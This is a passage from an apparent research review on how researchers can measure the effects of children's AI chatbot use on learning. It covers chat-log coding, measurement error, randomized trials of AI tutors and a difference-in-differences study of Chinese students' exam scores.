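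The AI's reply matters as well as the child's request. If a child demands the answer, a chatbot in a tutoring mode may give a hint instead. The child may then work through the hint, and so get practice, or keep asking for the answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) labels students' messages as answer-seeking or help-seeking, and marks when a student escalates by asking the chatbot just to give the answer.

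Asking children which type of user they are is not a good way to classify them. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), 70 percent of a group of adolescents said before a session that they wanted to check their understanding. But in a provisional coding of their messages, at least half of those who made any requests never asked the AI to check anything.

### Coding conversations, and the cost to privacy

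Companies hold most conversation logs, so researchers usually have to ask users to donate their own. ChatGPT lets users download their full history. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used this method to collect 202,590 conversations from 1,252 adults in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model can then sort the requests. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) includes an instruction for a model to check whether a student asked for help after a genuine attempt or immediately requested the full solution, which is close to what a study of children would need.

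When a model labels a child's requests, human coders have to check a sample of the labels, because small error rates can distort the counts of rare categories. Suppose 10 of a child's 100 requests are for finished answers, and the model labels 90 percent of each kind of request correctly. It finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly adds 9 of the other 90, so it counts 18 requests for finished answers instead of 10.

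Coding only the start of each conversation saves money, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this when assigning topics. But a study of outsourcing that did the same would miss children who start by asking for a hint and give up later.

Researchers will find it harder to code whether the child tried first, because she may have spent 20 minutes on paper before typing anything. They could ask her to photograph her work, or have the homework platform record when she opened the assignment. Even a one-tap question when she asks for help would probably be more accurate than a questionnaire a year later.

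Collecting children's chat histories raises serious privacy concerns. A history that contains a child's algebra may also contain her worries about her health or her parents, and things her friends told her in confidence. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes how researchers obtained parents' consent and teenagers' assent, then helped participants export their chats. They collected 344 conversations from 15 young people, far fewer than in the adult donations.

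Researchers can limit the intrusion. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, a script on the participant's device removed names and contact details before upload. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), which used young people's private messages on social media, software replaced conversation partners' names with numbered labels, and no researcher read the messages.

That protects the children well, but nobody can check the software's coding against the text. One compromise is to validate the coding on a small group who agree to let people read their text, then run the software on everyone else's devices and collect only the counts. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also recommends asking for consent repeatedly during a long study. This seems especially important for children, who may feel differently at 16 about something they agreed to at 11.

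Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may use chatbots differently when they know researchers are logging their chats. Donated chat histories partly avoid this because the conversations took place before anyone asked for them. However, donors can delete embarrassing conversations first.

### The exposure changes during the study

Two children born three years apart can both have "used AI at 12" but used very different tools. A child born in January 2011 was 12 in 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT often made mistakes in school mathematics. A child born in January 2014 was 12 in 2026, when she could photograph a worksheet and get correct solutions, use an agent that carries out multi-step tasks, or switch on a tutoring mode that asks her questions. The older child had more reason to check the answers and fewer opportunities to have AI do a whole assignment.

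People's habits change too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which users express feelings or thoughts, rather than ask for information or delegate a task, rose over three years from a few percent to about a fifth or more in each country.

Among children born in the same year, those who started using AI at 12 started with an older model than those who started at 15, so a difference between them could come from their starting age or from the product. Researchers need to study several birth years to separate the two, and even then they have to assume that the effect of starting age is similar across versions.

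Researchers can at least record which version of a chatbot each child used. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which describes data donated by 300 users, notes that ChatGPT exports include the time and model for each message. Researchers could also give the most popular chatbots the same 200 homework tasks every year and record how many each completes correctly from a single request. They would still apply the label "answer without trying" to uses in both 2023 and 2026, but readers could see how much more work the later use replaced.

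### What measurement error does to the result

Random error in reports of AI use usually makes its effect look smaller. Suppose 100 children who have AI do their homework average 60 on an unassisted test, while 100 similar children who don't average 70. The true loss is 10 points. Now suppose that 20 children in each group, chosen at random, misreport on a questionnaire whether they have AI do their homework. The children who say they do are then 80 who really do and 20 who don't, and they average 62. Those who say they don't average 68, so the loss appears to be 6 points.

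Measurement error that is related to the outcome can make AI use appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose AI has no effect, and 100 children outsource work to it while 100 do not. Each group contains 50 strong students who score 75 and 50 weak students who score 55, so both groups average 65. If 20 of the weak outsourcers deny outsourcing, the children who admit it score higher on average than the rest. If 20 of the strong outsourcers deny it instead, perhaps because they have more to lose, outsourcing looks harmful.

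| True effect | Who misreports | Reported outsourcers | Reported non-outsourcers | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | Nobody | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| −10 | 20 in each group, at random | 62 | 68 | −6 |
| 0 | 20 weak outsourcers | 67.5 | 63.3 | +4.2 |
| 0 | 20 strong outsourcers | 62.5 | 66.7 | −4.2 |

Zhao and colleagues found this second type of error in reports of social media use. Teenagers who under-reported their use by at least half an hour a day averaged 93.0 on the NIH Toolbox vocabulary test, about 0.4 SD below the accurate reporters' average of 96.7. The link between lower vocabulary and under-reporting remained after the researchers controlled for family income and parents' education. If children misreport AI use in the same way, a questionnaire would make AI look better for vocabulary than it is.

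Random error in self-reports weakens the observed correlation between AI use and an outcome, and the correlation between self-reports and logs suggests by how much. If the true correlation between AI use and a test score is −0.20, and self-reports correlate with true use at 0.38, the observed correlation will be about −0.20 × 0.38, or −0.08. With the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues found for the past year, it would be −0.04, about the size of the well-known screen-time associations. Those associations may therefore understate the true ones, although a correlation that small would also appear if there were almost no effect.

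Recruiting more children does not remove these errors. Money is better spent collecting logs from a few hundred children in a large survey, measuring how their answers differ from their logs at each level of ability, and correcting everyone's results accordingly. The correction works only if children who share their logs misreport in the same way as those who refuse. This is a big assumption when only about one in ten participants has usable logs, as in Zhao and colleagues' study.

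## Can randomized trials detect lasting effects?

Random assignment protects against confounding, and researchers know which students they offered an AI tool without relying on the students' own reports. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers on AI in education with designs strong enough to identify causal effects, up from 20 in March. But most of the best-known trials lasted a term or less, and researchers usually tested students as soon as the AI use ended.

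### Trials in schools

Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes in a Turkish trial of a plain chatbot and a guided tutor, which ran for four 90-minute sessions. Students took each closed-book exam right after practising, so the 17 percent loss in exam scores with the plain chatbot may not have lasted.

A six-week World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, used a lottery to allocate places in an after-school English program among volunteers from nine public secondary schools. A GPT-4 chatbot and a teacher guided students through twelve 90-minute sessions. Students who won places scored 0.31 SD higher than the comparison students on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.23 SD higher on the English part alone. The comparison students had no extra lessons, so these gains combine the effect of the chatbot with that of 18 extra hours of supervised English.

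*Teaching with Gemini*, by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI (2026), describes a trial in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes in each grade to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Both groups had the same lesson time, and their teachers had the same training. The Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher at the end (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), so the true benefit could be anything from tiny to very large. Students who started out strong gained the most.

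Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) ran a much longer trial, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Struggling students in those grades spent their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software without a chatbot.

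Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, roughly the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research. They mostly ignored the AI tutor on their screens. The median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and only 14.5 percent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The two-year trial therefore mainly tested practice software, with little use of AI.

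*Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of AI from that of ordinary software. It randomly assigned 8,647 primary pupils in 315 classes in rural China to software that used AI to tailor practice to each child, similar software without the tailoring, or activities without software. The tailored version did not significantly raise achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything more than a trivial gain. This counts against the hope that AI will teach better, but has little bearing on the fear that it will replace thinking, because such software adapts a child's exercises without doing them for her.

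### Trials in universities

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add a study assistant to their course websites. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and the instructor's own course materials. In courses that had sections with and without the assistant, students with it finished with grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD and only marginally significant.

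Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those used it once. If that 15 percent accounted for the whole 0.29 SD loss, they would have lost about 1.9 SD on average, enough to take an average student to the 3rd percentile. Asking a chatbot a few questions can't cause a loss that large. With 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in teaching and grading are a more likely explanation, although the assistant may also have led instructors to run their courses differently. Final grades also don't cleanly measure what students can do unassisted, because they often include coursework that students can do with any chatbot.

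Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They let instructors design their own AI tools, such as tutors that ask for an attempt before helping or simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 SD when they compared students.

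Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That is plausible, but the trial didn't compare instructor-designed tools with ready-made ones. The class-level estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. The researchers also dropped classes whose exams changed substantially during the study, which could distort the comparison if getting AI led some instructors to rewrite their exams.

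Both university trials lasted at least a term, while Contractor and Reyes gave their students up to 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay. Their study can distinguish a benefit that lasts a week from one that disappears when students lose access to the tool. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they report that about three-quarters of the same-day gain from AI access remained a week later. The October version reports that the gain faded among students who had AI write for them and remained among those who used it as a tutor. The students chose how to use AI, so this difference may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

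OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem step by step. More than 300 college students prepared for two exams in sessions of about 40 minutes, some with study mode and some with ordinary web search and YouTube. Those with study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI notes that the important question is whether such gains last.

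*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) has the longest follow-up of the studies discussed here. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to study AI concepts with either unrestricted ChatGPT or traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5 percent and the traditional group 68.5 percent, a gap of 0.68 SD.

| Trial | Participants and unit of assignment | Length of AI use | Outcome and timing | Effect |
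| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 Turkish high-school students, by class | Four sessions | Mathematics exam, same session | Plain chatbot −17%, guided tutor about 0 |
| Nigerian trial | Secondary students at nine schools, individually | Six weeks | English, digital skills and AI knowledge, at the end | +0.31 SD |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, by class | Eight weeks | Mathematics test, at the end | +0.26 SD |
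| Oreopoulos and Low | Struggling students in 18 Tennessee schools, by grade | Two years | District mathematics test, each term | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | 2,379 US undergraduates, by instructor | One term | Final course grades | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities, by class | One term or more | Supervised exams, end of term | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
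| Contractor and Reyes | About 210 US undergraduates, individually | 35 minutes | Knowledge test, same day and a week later | +0.25 to +0.27 SD, then about three-quarters of that |
| Barcaui | 120 Brazilian undergraduates, individually | One topic | Surprise test after 45 days | −0.68 SD |
| OpenAI | Over 300 college students, individually | About 40 minutes per exam | Two exams after studying | Microeconomics +15%, neuroscience unclear |

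### Forty-five days

The longest delay before an unassisted test in these trials is therefore 45 days, in Barcaui's study of adults. Only 85 of the 120 participants took that surprise test. If those who missed it in the traditional group were the weaker students, their absence would explain part of the 11-point gap. A trial that followed children from age 11 to 17 would have to retain them for about 50 times as long.

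The next school trials won't follow pupils for much longer. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces three English trials for 2027, two of which will give a follow-up test one to three weeks after pupils learn the material. One of them will also examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI, which the trials in the table did not measure.

Most of the trials measured only what students had just studied. The World Bank team also found that its Nigerian students did better on their ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme had. The Tennessee test covers general mathematics, so it would detect some gains beyond the practised exercises. Contractor and Reyes asked for analytical essays, which require more than recall, but students wrote about the same topic again a week later.

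*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports the UK trial that Google cites in support of LearnLM. The trial randomly assigned each session to AI or human tutoring, so the same pupil could have both, and tested pupils on new problems from the next topic. This design works well for comparing the two kinds of session, but it can't reveal a lasting effect on a pupil, because any such effect would carry over into later sessions of both kinds.

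Creativity is the only general ability with a follow-up of about a month. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment in which 61 college students did creative tasks for a week and returned on the 30th day. Students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage when they worked without it, but did not fall below where they had started. Their ideas, however, remained more alike than those of the other students. Individual test scores would miss this change because they don't measure variety within a group. Sixty-one people are too few to settle whether the effect is real, but a school trial could easily check for it by measuring how similar children's essays are to one another.

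None of the trials in the table tested whether students had become better or worse at reasoning in unfamiliar subjects, doubting false claims, or persisting alone with hard problems.

### When the comparison group uses AI too

Researchers usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Comparing people by how much they used the tool can be misleading. In an example from Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), a district in Arizona gave 6,000 middle schoolers a practice site with an AI tutor, and students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less. But the more frequent users may have been more motivated, and might have scored higher even without the site.

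A school deciding whether to offer a tool needs the intention-to-treat effect, because some students in any school will ignore the tool. Someone who wants to know what using the tool does to a child needs the effect on students who use it. That effect is larger, and researchers can estimate it by scaling up the intention-to-treat effect. For Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation has an effect of 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organization's founder, explains that he prefers this figure.

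Scaling a measured effect up to full use depends on assumptions that can double the estimate. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of students in the Gemini classes reached the intended 12 hours. The researchers estimate the effect of reaching 12 hours at 0.38 SD, which is close to 0.26 divided by 0.69. This calculation assumes that students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing, even if they did 10. The researchers also estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which comes to about 0.19 SD for 12 hours, half the first estimate.

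The harder problem is that children in the comparison group can use a free chatbot at home. Suppose a trial offers half of a group of 14-year-olds a chatbot for their homework, and that using one lowers scores on a later reasoning test by 0.20 SD. If all the children offered the chatbot used it and no others did, the groups would differ by 0.20 SD. If instead 95 percent of the offered group and 80 percent of the comparison group use one, the average score falls by 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 SD in the offered group and by 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 SD in the comparison group, so the groups differ by only 0.03 SD.

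The visible effect is 6.7 times smaller than the true one. The number of children a trial needs rises with the square of that ratio, so this trial needs about 44 times as many. Under the usual conventions, that means roughly 35,000 children instead of 800, not counting the extra children needed if whole classes or schools are assigned together.

| Offered group using AI | Comparison group using AI | Visible effect (true effect −0.20 SD) | Children needed, relative to full compliance |
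| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | −0.20 SD | 1 |
| 95% | 20% | −0.15 SD | 1.8 |
| 95% | 50% | −0.09 SD | 5 |
| 95% | 80% | −0.03 SD | 44 |
| 95% | 90% | −0.01 SD | 400 |

Dividing −0.03 by the 15-point difference in use recovers the true effect of −0.20 SD, but it also widens the margin of error from 0.03 SD to 0.20 SD. The data would then be consistent with anything from no harm to twice the true harm.

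The recovered figure also describes only the 15 percent of children whose use depended on the offer. The trial does not measure the effect on the 80 percent who would use a chatbot anyway, including the heavy users parents worry about most. Longer trials have a bigger problem, because the share of the comparison group using AI may rise from half in the first year to 80 or 90 percent by the third. If a trial finds no difference after three years, AI may be harmless, or both groups may have been using it.

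AI use usually varies in amount and kind, which can help or hurt a trial. If children in the comparison group use chatbots for ten minutes a week and those in the treatment group use them for three hours, the contrast is bigger than the percentage of users in each group suggests. If both groups do their homework with a chatbot at home and one also has a guided tutor at school, the trial measures what the tutor adds to ordinary chatbot use, rather than the effect of using AI at all.

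### Designs that could go further

Assigning whole schools reduces spillover. When researchers assign individual pupils, a child without the tool can borrow a classmate's answers, and when they assign grades or classes, teachers in the same school can still exchange ideas. Assigning schools also lets researchers measure how teachers change homework once every pupil has AI, which they would miss with smaller units. However, it makes estimates less precise because there are fewer units to randomize and schools differ a good deal from one another. Oreopoulos and Low randomized 53 grade groups across 18 schools, but would have had only 18 units if they had assigned schools. Assigning schools also doesn't prevent pupils from using chatbots at home.

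In a delayed-start design, everyone eventually gets the tool, and a lottery decides when. Li and colleagues used this design, with classes adopting AI either immediately or a term later. One term is too short to reveal much about lasting effects, but the delay could be years long. Researchers could randomly assign schools to introduce AI for homework at age 11 or 14, then test all the children without AI at 17. This would resemble the staggered arrival of television in the United States. The comparison would show whether starting early matters, but if AI harms 15-year-olds as much as 12-year-olds, the harm that both groups suffer would cancel out.

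In an encouragement design, everyone is free to use AI or not, and researchers encourage a randomly chosen group to use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026) reports one from an econometrics course at a Chilean university. Before the midterm, the researcher encouraged some students to try a study assistant built for the course. They reported using it more than the other students did, but did no better on the exam.

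Encouragement is inexpensive and easy to defend ethically, but it usually changes behaviour only a little. If it raises use from 60 to 75 percent, the measured effect shrinks by the same factor of 6.7 as in the example above. A school system that already tests every pupil could still reach 35,000 children at little extra cost. The message must also affect outcomes only through AI use. A reminder to try the assistant before the exam might lead some students to open their notes as well, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effect of the extra revision.

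Where nearly all children already use AI, researchers have more room to reduce use than to increase it. They could randomly choose schools to move essay writing into class by hand for two years, or pay randomly chosen families to keep chatbots out of homework. If either approach cut use from 80 to 30 percent, the trial would need 4 times as many children as with full compliance, instead of 44 times. Contractor and Reyes achieved near-zero AI use in their comparison group, but they had proctors in the room. Blocking AI on the school network does not stop children from using it on their phones, so a restriction trial needs logs to measure how the restriction changed AI use.

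Trials that restrict AI use also test a slightly different question, which is what happens when a child who relies on AI stops. This can help distinguish a delay from permanent harm. If children who stop at 14 are no better off at 17 than those who carried on, either the earlier use did no damage or the damage did not heal. To tell which, researchers would need to compare them with children who had never started, and they can't randomly assign children to that group after the fact.

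The last option is to give every child AI and vary how it helps, as Bastani and colleagues did with their plain and guided versions. The Hechinger Report describes a five-month Python course in Taiwan in which students whose problems adapted to them did better on the final exam than students who got problems in a fixed order. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help combined with a rule that students must get three answers in a row right before moving on. The rule alone did not improve scores on a delayed test. The most encouraging results came from the rule and the AI together, though they were only marginally significant.

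In one experiment, students studied economics for 25 minutes with an AI tutor that was available either throughout or only after the first 10 minutes. Unrestricted access produced most of the learning gain on the test that followed, although making students try alone first might seem safer. A short experiment like this can't show whether the result would hold a month later.

A trial that compares two versions of an AI avoids withholding AI from anyone, but it can establish only which version is better. If both slow children's development equally, the scores will match. A third group with restricted AI use would make the slowdown detectable, but would also bring back the problem of compliance.

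Any study that runs for years also has to deal with changes to the product. Google upgraded Gemini during the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, and Khan Academy made its tutor open by default in the middle of the second year in Tennessee. Both teams accepted the change, as any school would have to. Mitchell and colleagues add that scheduled sessions over long periods cause participants to drop out, and that people who volunteer for such studies may differ from those who don't. The chatbot trials they cite as examples, which mostly concern loneliness, attachment and companionship, lasted three to twelve weeks.

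### Is it right to randomize children?

People who object to withholding AI from a comparison group can point to real gains. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, a class that went without Gemini may have lost a substantial amount of learning. Poorer children in the comparison group may lose the most, because richer families can buy human or AI tutoring when a school doesn't provide it.

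Nobody knew in advance that Gemini would help. Maryland's provost asked for the trial described above before giving Gemini's study assistant to all 40,000 students, and the result, though doubtful, showed no sign of a benefit. School systems are already deciding who gets AI, on very little evidence. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) notes that New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students. Assigning access by lottery is at least as fair to children as assigning it by district, and it produces evidence that assignment by district may not. Researchers can soften the objection by giving the comparison group the tool later, or by giving it something else useful. *Effects of GenAI on Rural Children Creativity* (Chen, 2025) registers a trial of the second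 kind for 17 Chinese primary schools, comparing generative AI with a search engine.

Assigning AI raises the opposite worry, that the trial itself could harm children. A school could make up the Turkish students' exam loss with some extra lessons. But a trial that assigned 11-year-olds to do their homework with a plain chatbot for three years, to test whether it stunts their reasoning, would expose them to the harm the researchers suspect. Supporters could argue that such a trial adds little to the AI use that is already part of ordinary life, since a National Literacy Trust survey cited by the Education Endowment Foundation found that two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds already use AI for literacy and learning. That argument is reasonable for a 16-year-old who uses a chatbot every day but much weaker for a child who has not started, and widespread use does not show that AI is safe.

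Medical researchers have dealt with a similar difficulty in studying smoking. No ethics committee would let them assign teenagers to smoke, but they can randomly assign smokers to get help with quitting. Trials that restrict children's AI use, or that compare a guided tutor with the chatbot children already have, likewise only move children towards what researchers expect to be safer.

Consent is harder to obtain when a trial randomizes whole schools. Google's team collected consent from parents and teachers and assent from the students in Sierra Leone. But a family that refuses to take part in a whole-school trial can only keep its child's scores out of the data; it cannot exempt the child from the policy. The UK trial raised a separate question about disclosure. Oreopoulos and Low say its tutor was presented to pupils as human, although AI drafted the messages and a human tutor checked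 them. Telling pupils about the AI might have changed how they responded, which is a scientific reason for not telling them, but parents may still want to know.

A long trial should also have an independent board that reviews the results each year and can stop the trial if one group is falling behind. The board will catch a large loss, but it may miss a slow one for years because AI use in the comparison group dilutes the difference. This is another reason not to assign children to a condition that researchers suspect is harmful. It also means that researchers are least likely to get permission to run, or be able to enforce, the trial that would most directly test the question parents ask, in which a lottery gives some 11-year-olds unrestricted use of a chatbot for years and keeps it from others.

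## What can natural experiments show?

Many children have started using chatbots without restrictions on their own. Some started early, some late and some not at all, and a natural experiment uses these differences in place of random assignment. Two large studies from June 2026 use this approach. One compares students who started using AI with students who never did, and the other compares homework that is easy to delegate to a chatbot with homework that is not.

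### Comparing changes instead of scores

Strömberg and colleagues studied a county in central China with over a million people and a GDP per head of just under 6,000 US dollars. The local education bureau gave them 30 months of marks from nine schools, recorded in a digital grading system. In late June 2025 the bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. The survey included 26,811 students, 90 percent of the county's secondary enrolment. About 80 percent had started using AI by then, whereas hardly any had in the autumn of 2022.

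The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. The invented numbers below show the calculation for students who started using AI in October 2024. A score of 100 is the average for students not using AI.

| Group | September 2024 | March 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started using AI in October | 102 | 83 | −19 |
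| Never used AI | 99 | 100 | +1 |

The estimated effect is −19 − 1 = −20 points. Comparing only the March scores would give −17, because the AI users began three points ahead. Comparing the users only with their own earlier scores would give −19, because that comparison ignores whatever raised everyone's marks by a point, such as an easier exam.

In the real data, students started in many different months, a pattern called staggered adoption. For each starting month, the researchers took those students' change since the month before they started and subtracted the change among never-users over the same period. They averaged these differences by the number of months since starting, so the estimate for six months after starting combines students who began in different years.

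Older methods also used earlier adopters as a comparison group for later ones, which can badly distort the estimated effect. Suppose AI lowers every user's score by 4 points a month for the first five months. Ming starts in September and Lan starts in December. Between November and January both lose 8 points, so comparing Lan with Ming shows no effect. The problem is visible in the Chinese data, where the older method gives an average loss of 10 percent over all the months since adoption and the comparison with never-users gives 13 percent.

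The loss on monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off at 20 percent, while homework scores settled 18 percent higher. Exam losses were larger in grades 7 to 9 (24 percent) than in grades 10 to 12 (17 percent), and larger for the third of students with the best marks at the start (24 percent) than for the weakest third (16 percent). Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 percent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the loss, but students who were falling behind may also have used it more.

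### Would the two groups have moved together?

The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that users' marks would have changed by the same amount as never-users' marks if the users had not started using AI. The two groups' marks can start at different levels.

There is unusually good evidence that students who adopted AI were similar to never-users beforehand. Over the ten months before adoption, the two groups' average exam scores moved in step and differed by only about 0.2 percent. Adoption also varied only slightly with gender and parents' occupation. Boys were 2.5 percentage points more likely than girls to adopt AI, and children of parents in knowledge-intensive jobs were 4 points more likely than others. Most screen-time surveys lacked such evidence because they did not record what heavy users were like before they became heavy users.

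Even if AI users and non-users follow parallel trends until the users start, something else may affect the users in the month they start. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who migrate for work, as many in parts of China do. Children left behind often do much worse at school. If such a child turns to a chatbot because nobody is at home to help with homework, the estimated effect of AI will include the effect of the parents' absence.

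Strömberg and colleagues reply that if shocks of this size were common, they would also show up among students who did not use AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when nearly all students were non-users. Only five non-users in the data ever lost more than 20 percent over six months. The World Bank accepts that shocks cannot be the full explanation and thinks they probably play a very minor role.

This reply is a strong argument against shocks explaining the entire loss, but a weaker one against their explaining part of it, since a smaller shock could add a few points to a real effect of AI. The rarity of large falls is also a little odd. If parents' migration often causes large drops in achievement, one would expect more than five among thousands of teenagers over two and a half years. Large falls are rare partly because marks are averaged over seven to nine subjects, so poor marks in physics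 alone barely change the average. In a single subject, falls of 20 percent occurred in about 4 percent of non-users' monthly records.

### Remembered start dates

The calculation depends entirely on the month in which each student reported starting to use AI, and some students reported it up to three years later. Teachers told students to look up the registration date in their AI apps, but nobody checked whether they did. *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists the self-reports among the study's limitations, along with the indirect measure of homework time and the lack of detail on the exams' quality.

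Strömberg and colleagues consider how errors in students' reported start dates could affect the results. If students gave dates that were too late, their marks would begin to fall before the reported start, and they don't. If students gave dates that were too early, perhaps because they opened an account and ignored it for months, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it really did. That could explain part of the six-month build-up but would not change the size of the full loss.

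A more damaging error arises if the outcome influences the estimated date of adoption. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* how this can produce an apparent effect where none exists. They re-examined a study that dated each scientist's adoption of AI from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Scientists who submit more papers in a month have more chances of a flag, so the method selects unusually productive months as starting points and unusually quiet ones as the "before" period.

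Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors on whom AI had no effect, and the method still showed a lasting rise in output. When they flagged real papers for containing the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find" instead of signs of AI, the false effect was as large as the original one (0.37 against 0.36). Education researchers should avoid the similar approach of dating a child's AI use from the first suspiciously fast or perfect homework.

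A survey does not have this mechanical flaw, but errors in memory could produce a similar one. A student whose marks collapsed one winter may later misremember that winter as when he started using AI. His marks would then fall exactly at the reported date, with no earlier decline, which is the pattern that makes the Chinese results look convincing.

The start dates in the study give some reason to worry. The researchers estimate that students who had been using AI for five months were scoring about 25 percent lower in early 2023. Those students must have reported starting in the autumn of 2022, and one group the researchers follow gave October 2022 as their starting month. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. China banned it, although some students reached it through a VPN, and Doubao, later one of the country's most popular chatbots, did not appear until August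 2023.

Some students reported starting to use AI for homework in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it is unclear what tool they could have used. If they really started a year later, AI use would not explain why their marks fell in early 2023. They may have found ChatGPT within weeks of its release and fallen behind very quickly, or something other than AI may have lowered their marks. Either way, the estimates for the earliest users deserve little weight.

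The estimates for later users are more believable. Adoption jumped in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Starting because of a popular new product is less likely to bias the estimates than starting because of trouble at home, which could itself cause a loss. For students who started in January 2025, the loss five months later was about 16 percent, the smallest in the series.

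The researchers suggest that losses shrank because students or teachers adapted, and note that the October 2022 group's losses shrank too. A cleaner test would compare students who started in months of big releases with those who started in quiet months. If personal shocks caused much of the loss, the first group should have lost less.

### Effects on classmates

Difference-in-differences also assumes that one student's AI use doesn't affect other students' marks. If teachers set easier exams in classes full of AI users, the users' marks will be inflated and the study will understate the harm. It will also understate the harm if AI users have more free time and distract classmates who still do their own homework, because the comparison group's marks will fall too.

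To check whether easier exams had skewed their result, Strömberg and colleagues used county-wide exams, which are the same in every school and were available for grades 9 and 12. The loss on these was 23 percent, close to the main result. To check for effects on classmates, they tested whether never-users did worse as more of their class took up AI. Going from no users in a class to all users was associated with a drop of 1.1 points among never-users, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. An effect on classmates of more than 3 or 4 points is therefore unlikely.

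The same test by grade within each school is much less precise, with a margin of nearly 5 points. Neither test could detect an effect that reached the whole county at once, such as teachers everywhere giving up on homework, because both compare students in the same month.

### The entrance exams

Monthly exams test recent lessons. Entrance exams for high school (the Zhongkao) and college (the Gaokao) cover years of material, require students to combine topics, and have outside examiners, so they come closer to measuring what students have retained. The table shows the estimated losses on entrance exams and regular exams in June 2025.

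| Exam | All AI users | Users for two years or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-school entrance exam (grade 9) | −7% | −24% |
| Regular exam (grade 9) | −14% | −21% |
| College entrance exam (grade 12) | −7% | −18% |
| Regular exam (grade 12) | −11% | −14% |

The researchers interpret this as a loss that builds up slowly. Students who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the entrance exam material before then, while those who started in early 2023 had learned much less of it. If the researchers are right, a study that lasts one term will underestimate the eventual loss.

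The evidence for an effect on the exam that students sit only once is weaker than for the monthly exams, as Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge. There are no earlier scores on the same exam to show whether users and non-users followed similar trends before adoption. The researchers therefore estimated the effect in two other ways. A regression that controls for an earlier score gives a loss of about 5 percent for all users. Using the last regular exam before adoption as the baseline gives the 7 percent loss in the table, but this compares two different kinds of exam. Reassuringly, the grade 12 students who later used AI and those who never did had almost identical scores on the high-school entrance exam in June 2022.

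The figures of 24 and 18 percent rest on a small group of early users whose reported dates are the hardest to believe. Two years before June 2025 is June 2023, when few students in the county used AI and Doubao did not yet exist. The 5 to 7 percent average draws on far more students, most of whom started after good free chatbots had become common, and is the safer estimate of how AI use had affected entrance-exam results by 2025.

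### Is the loss too large to believe?

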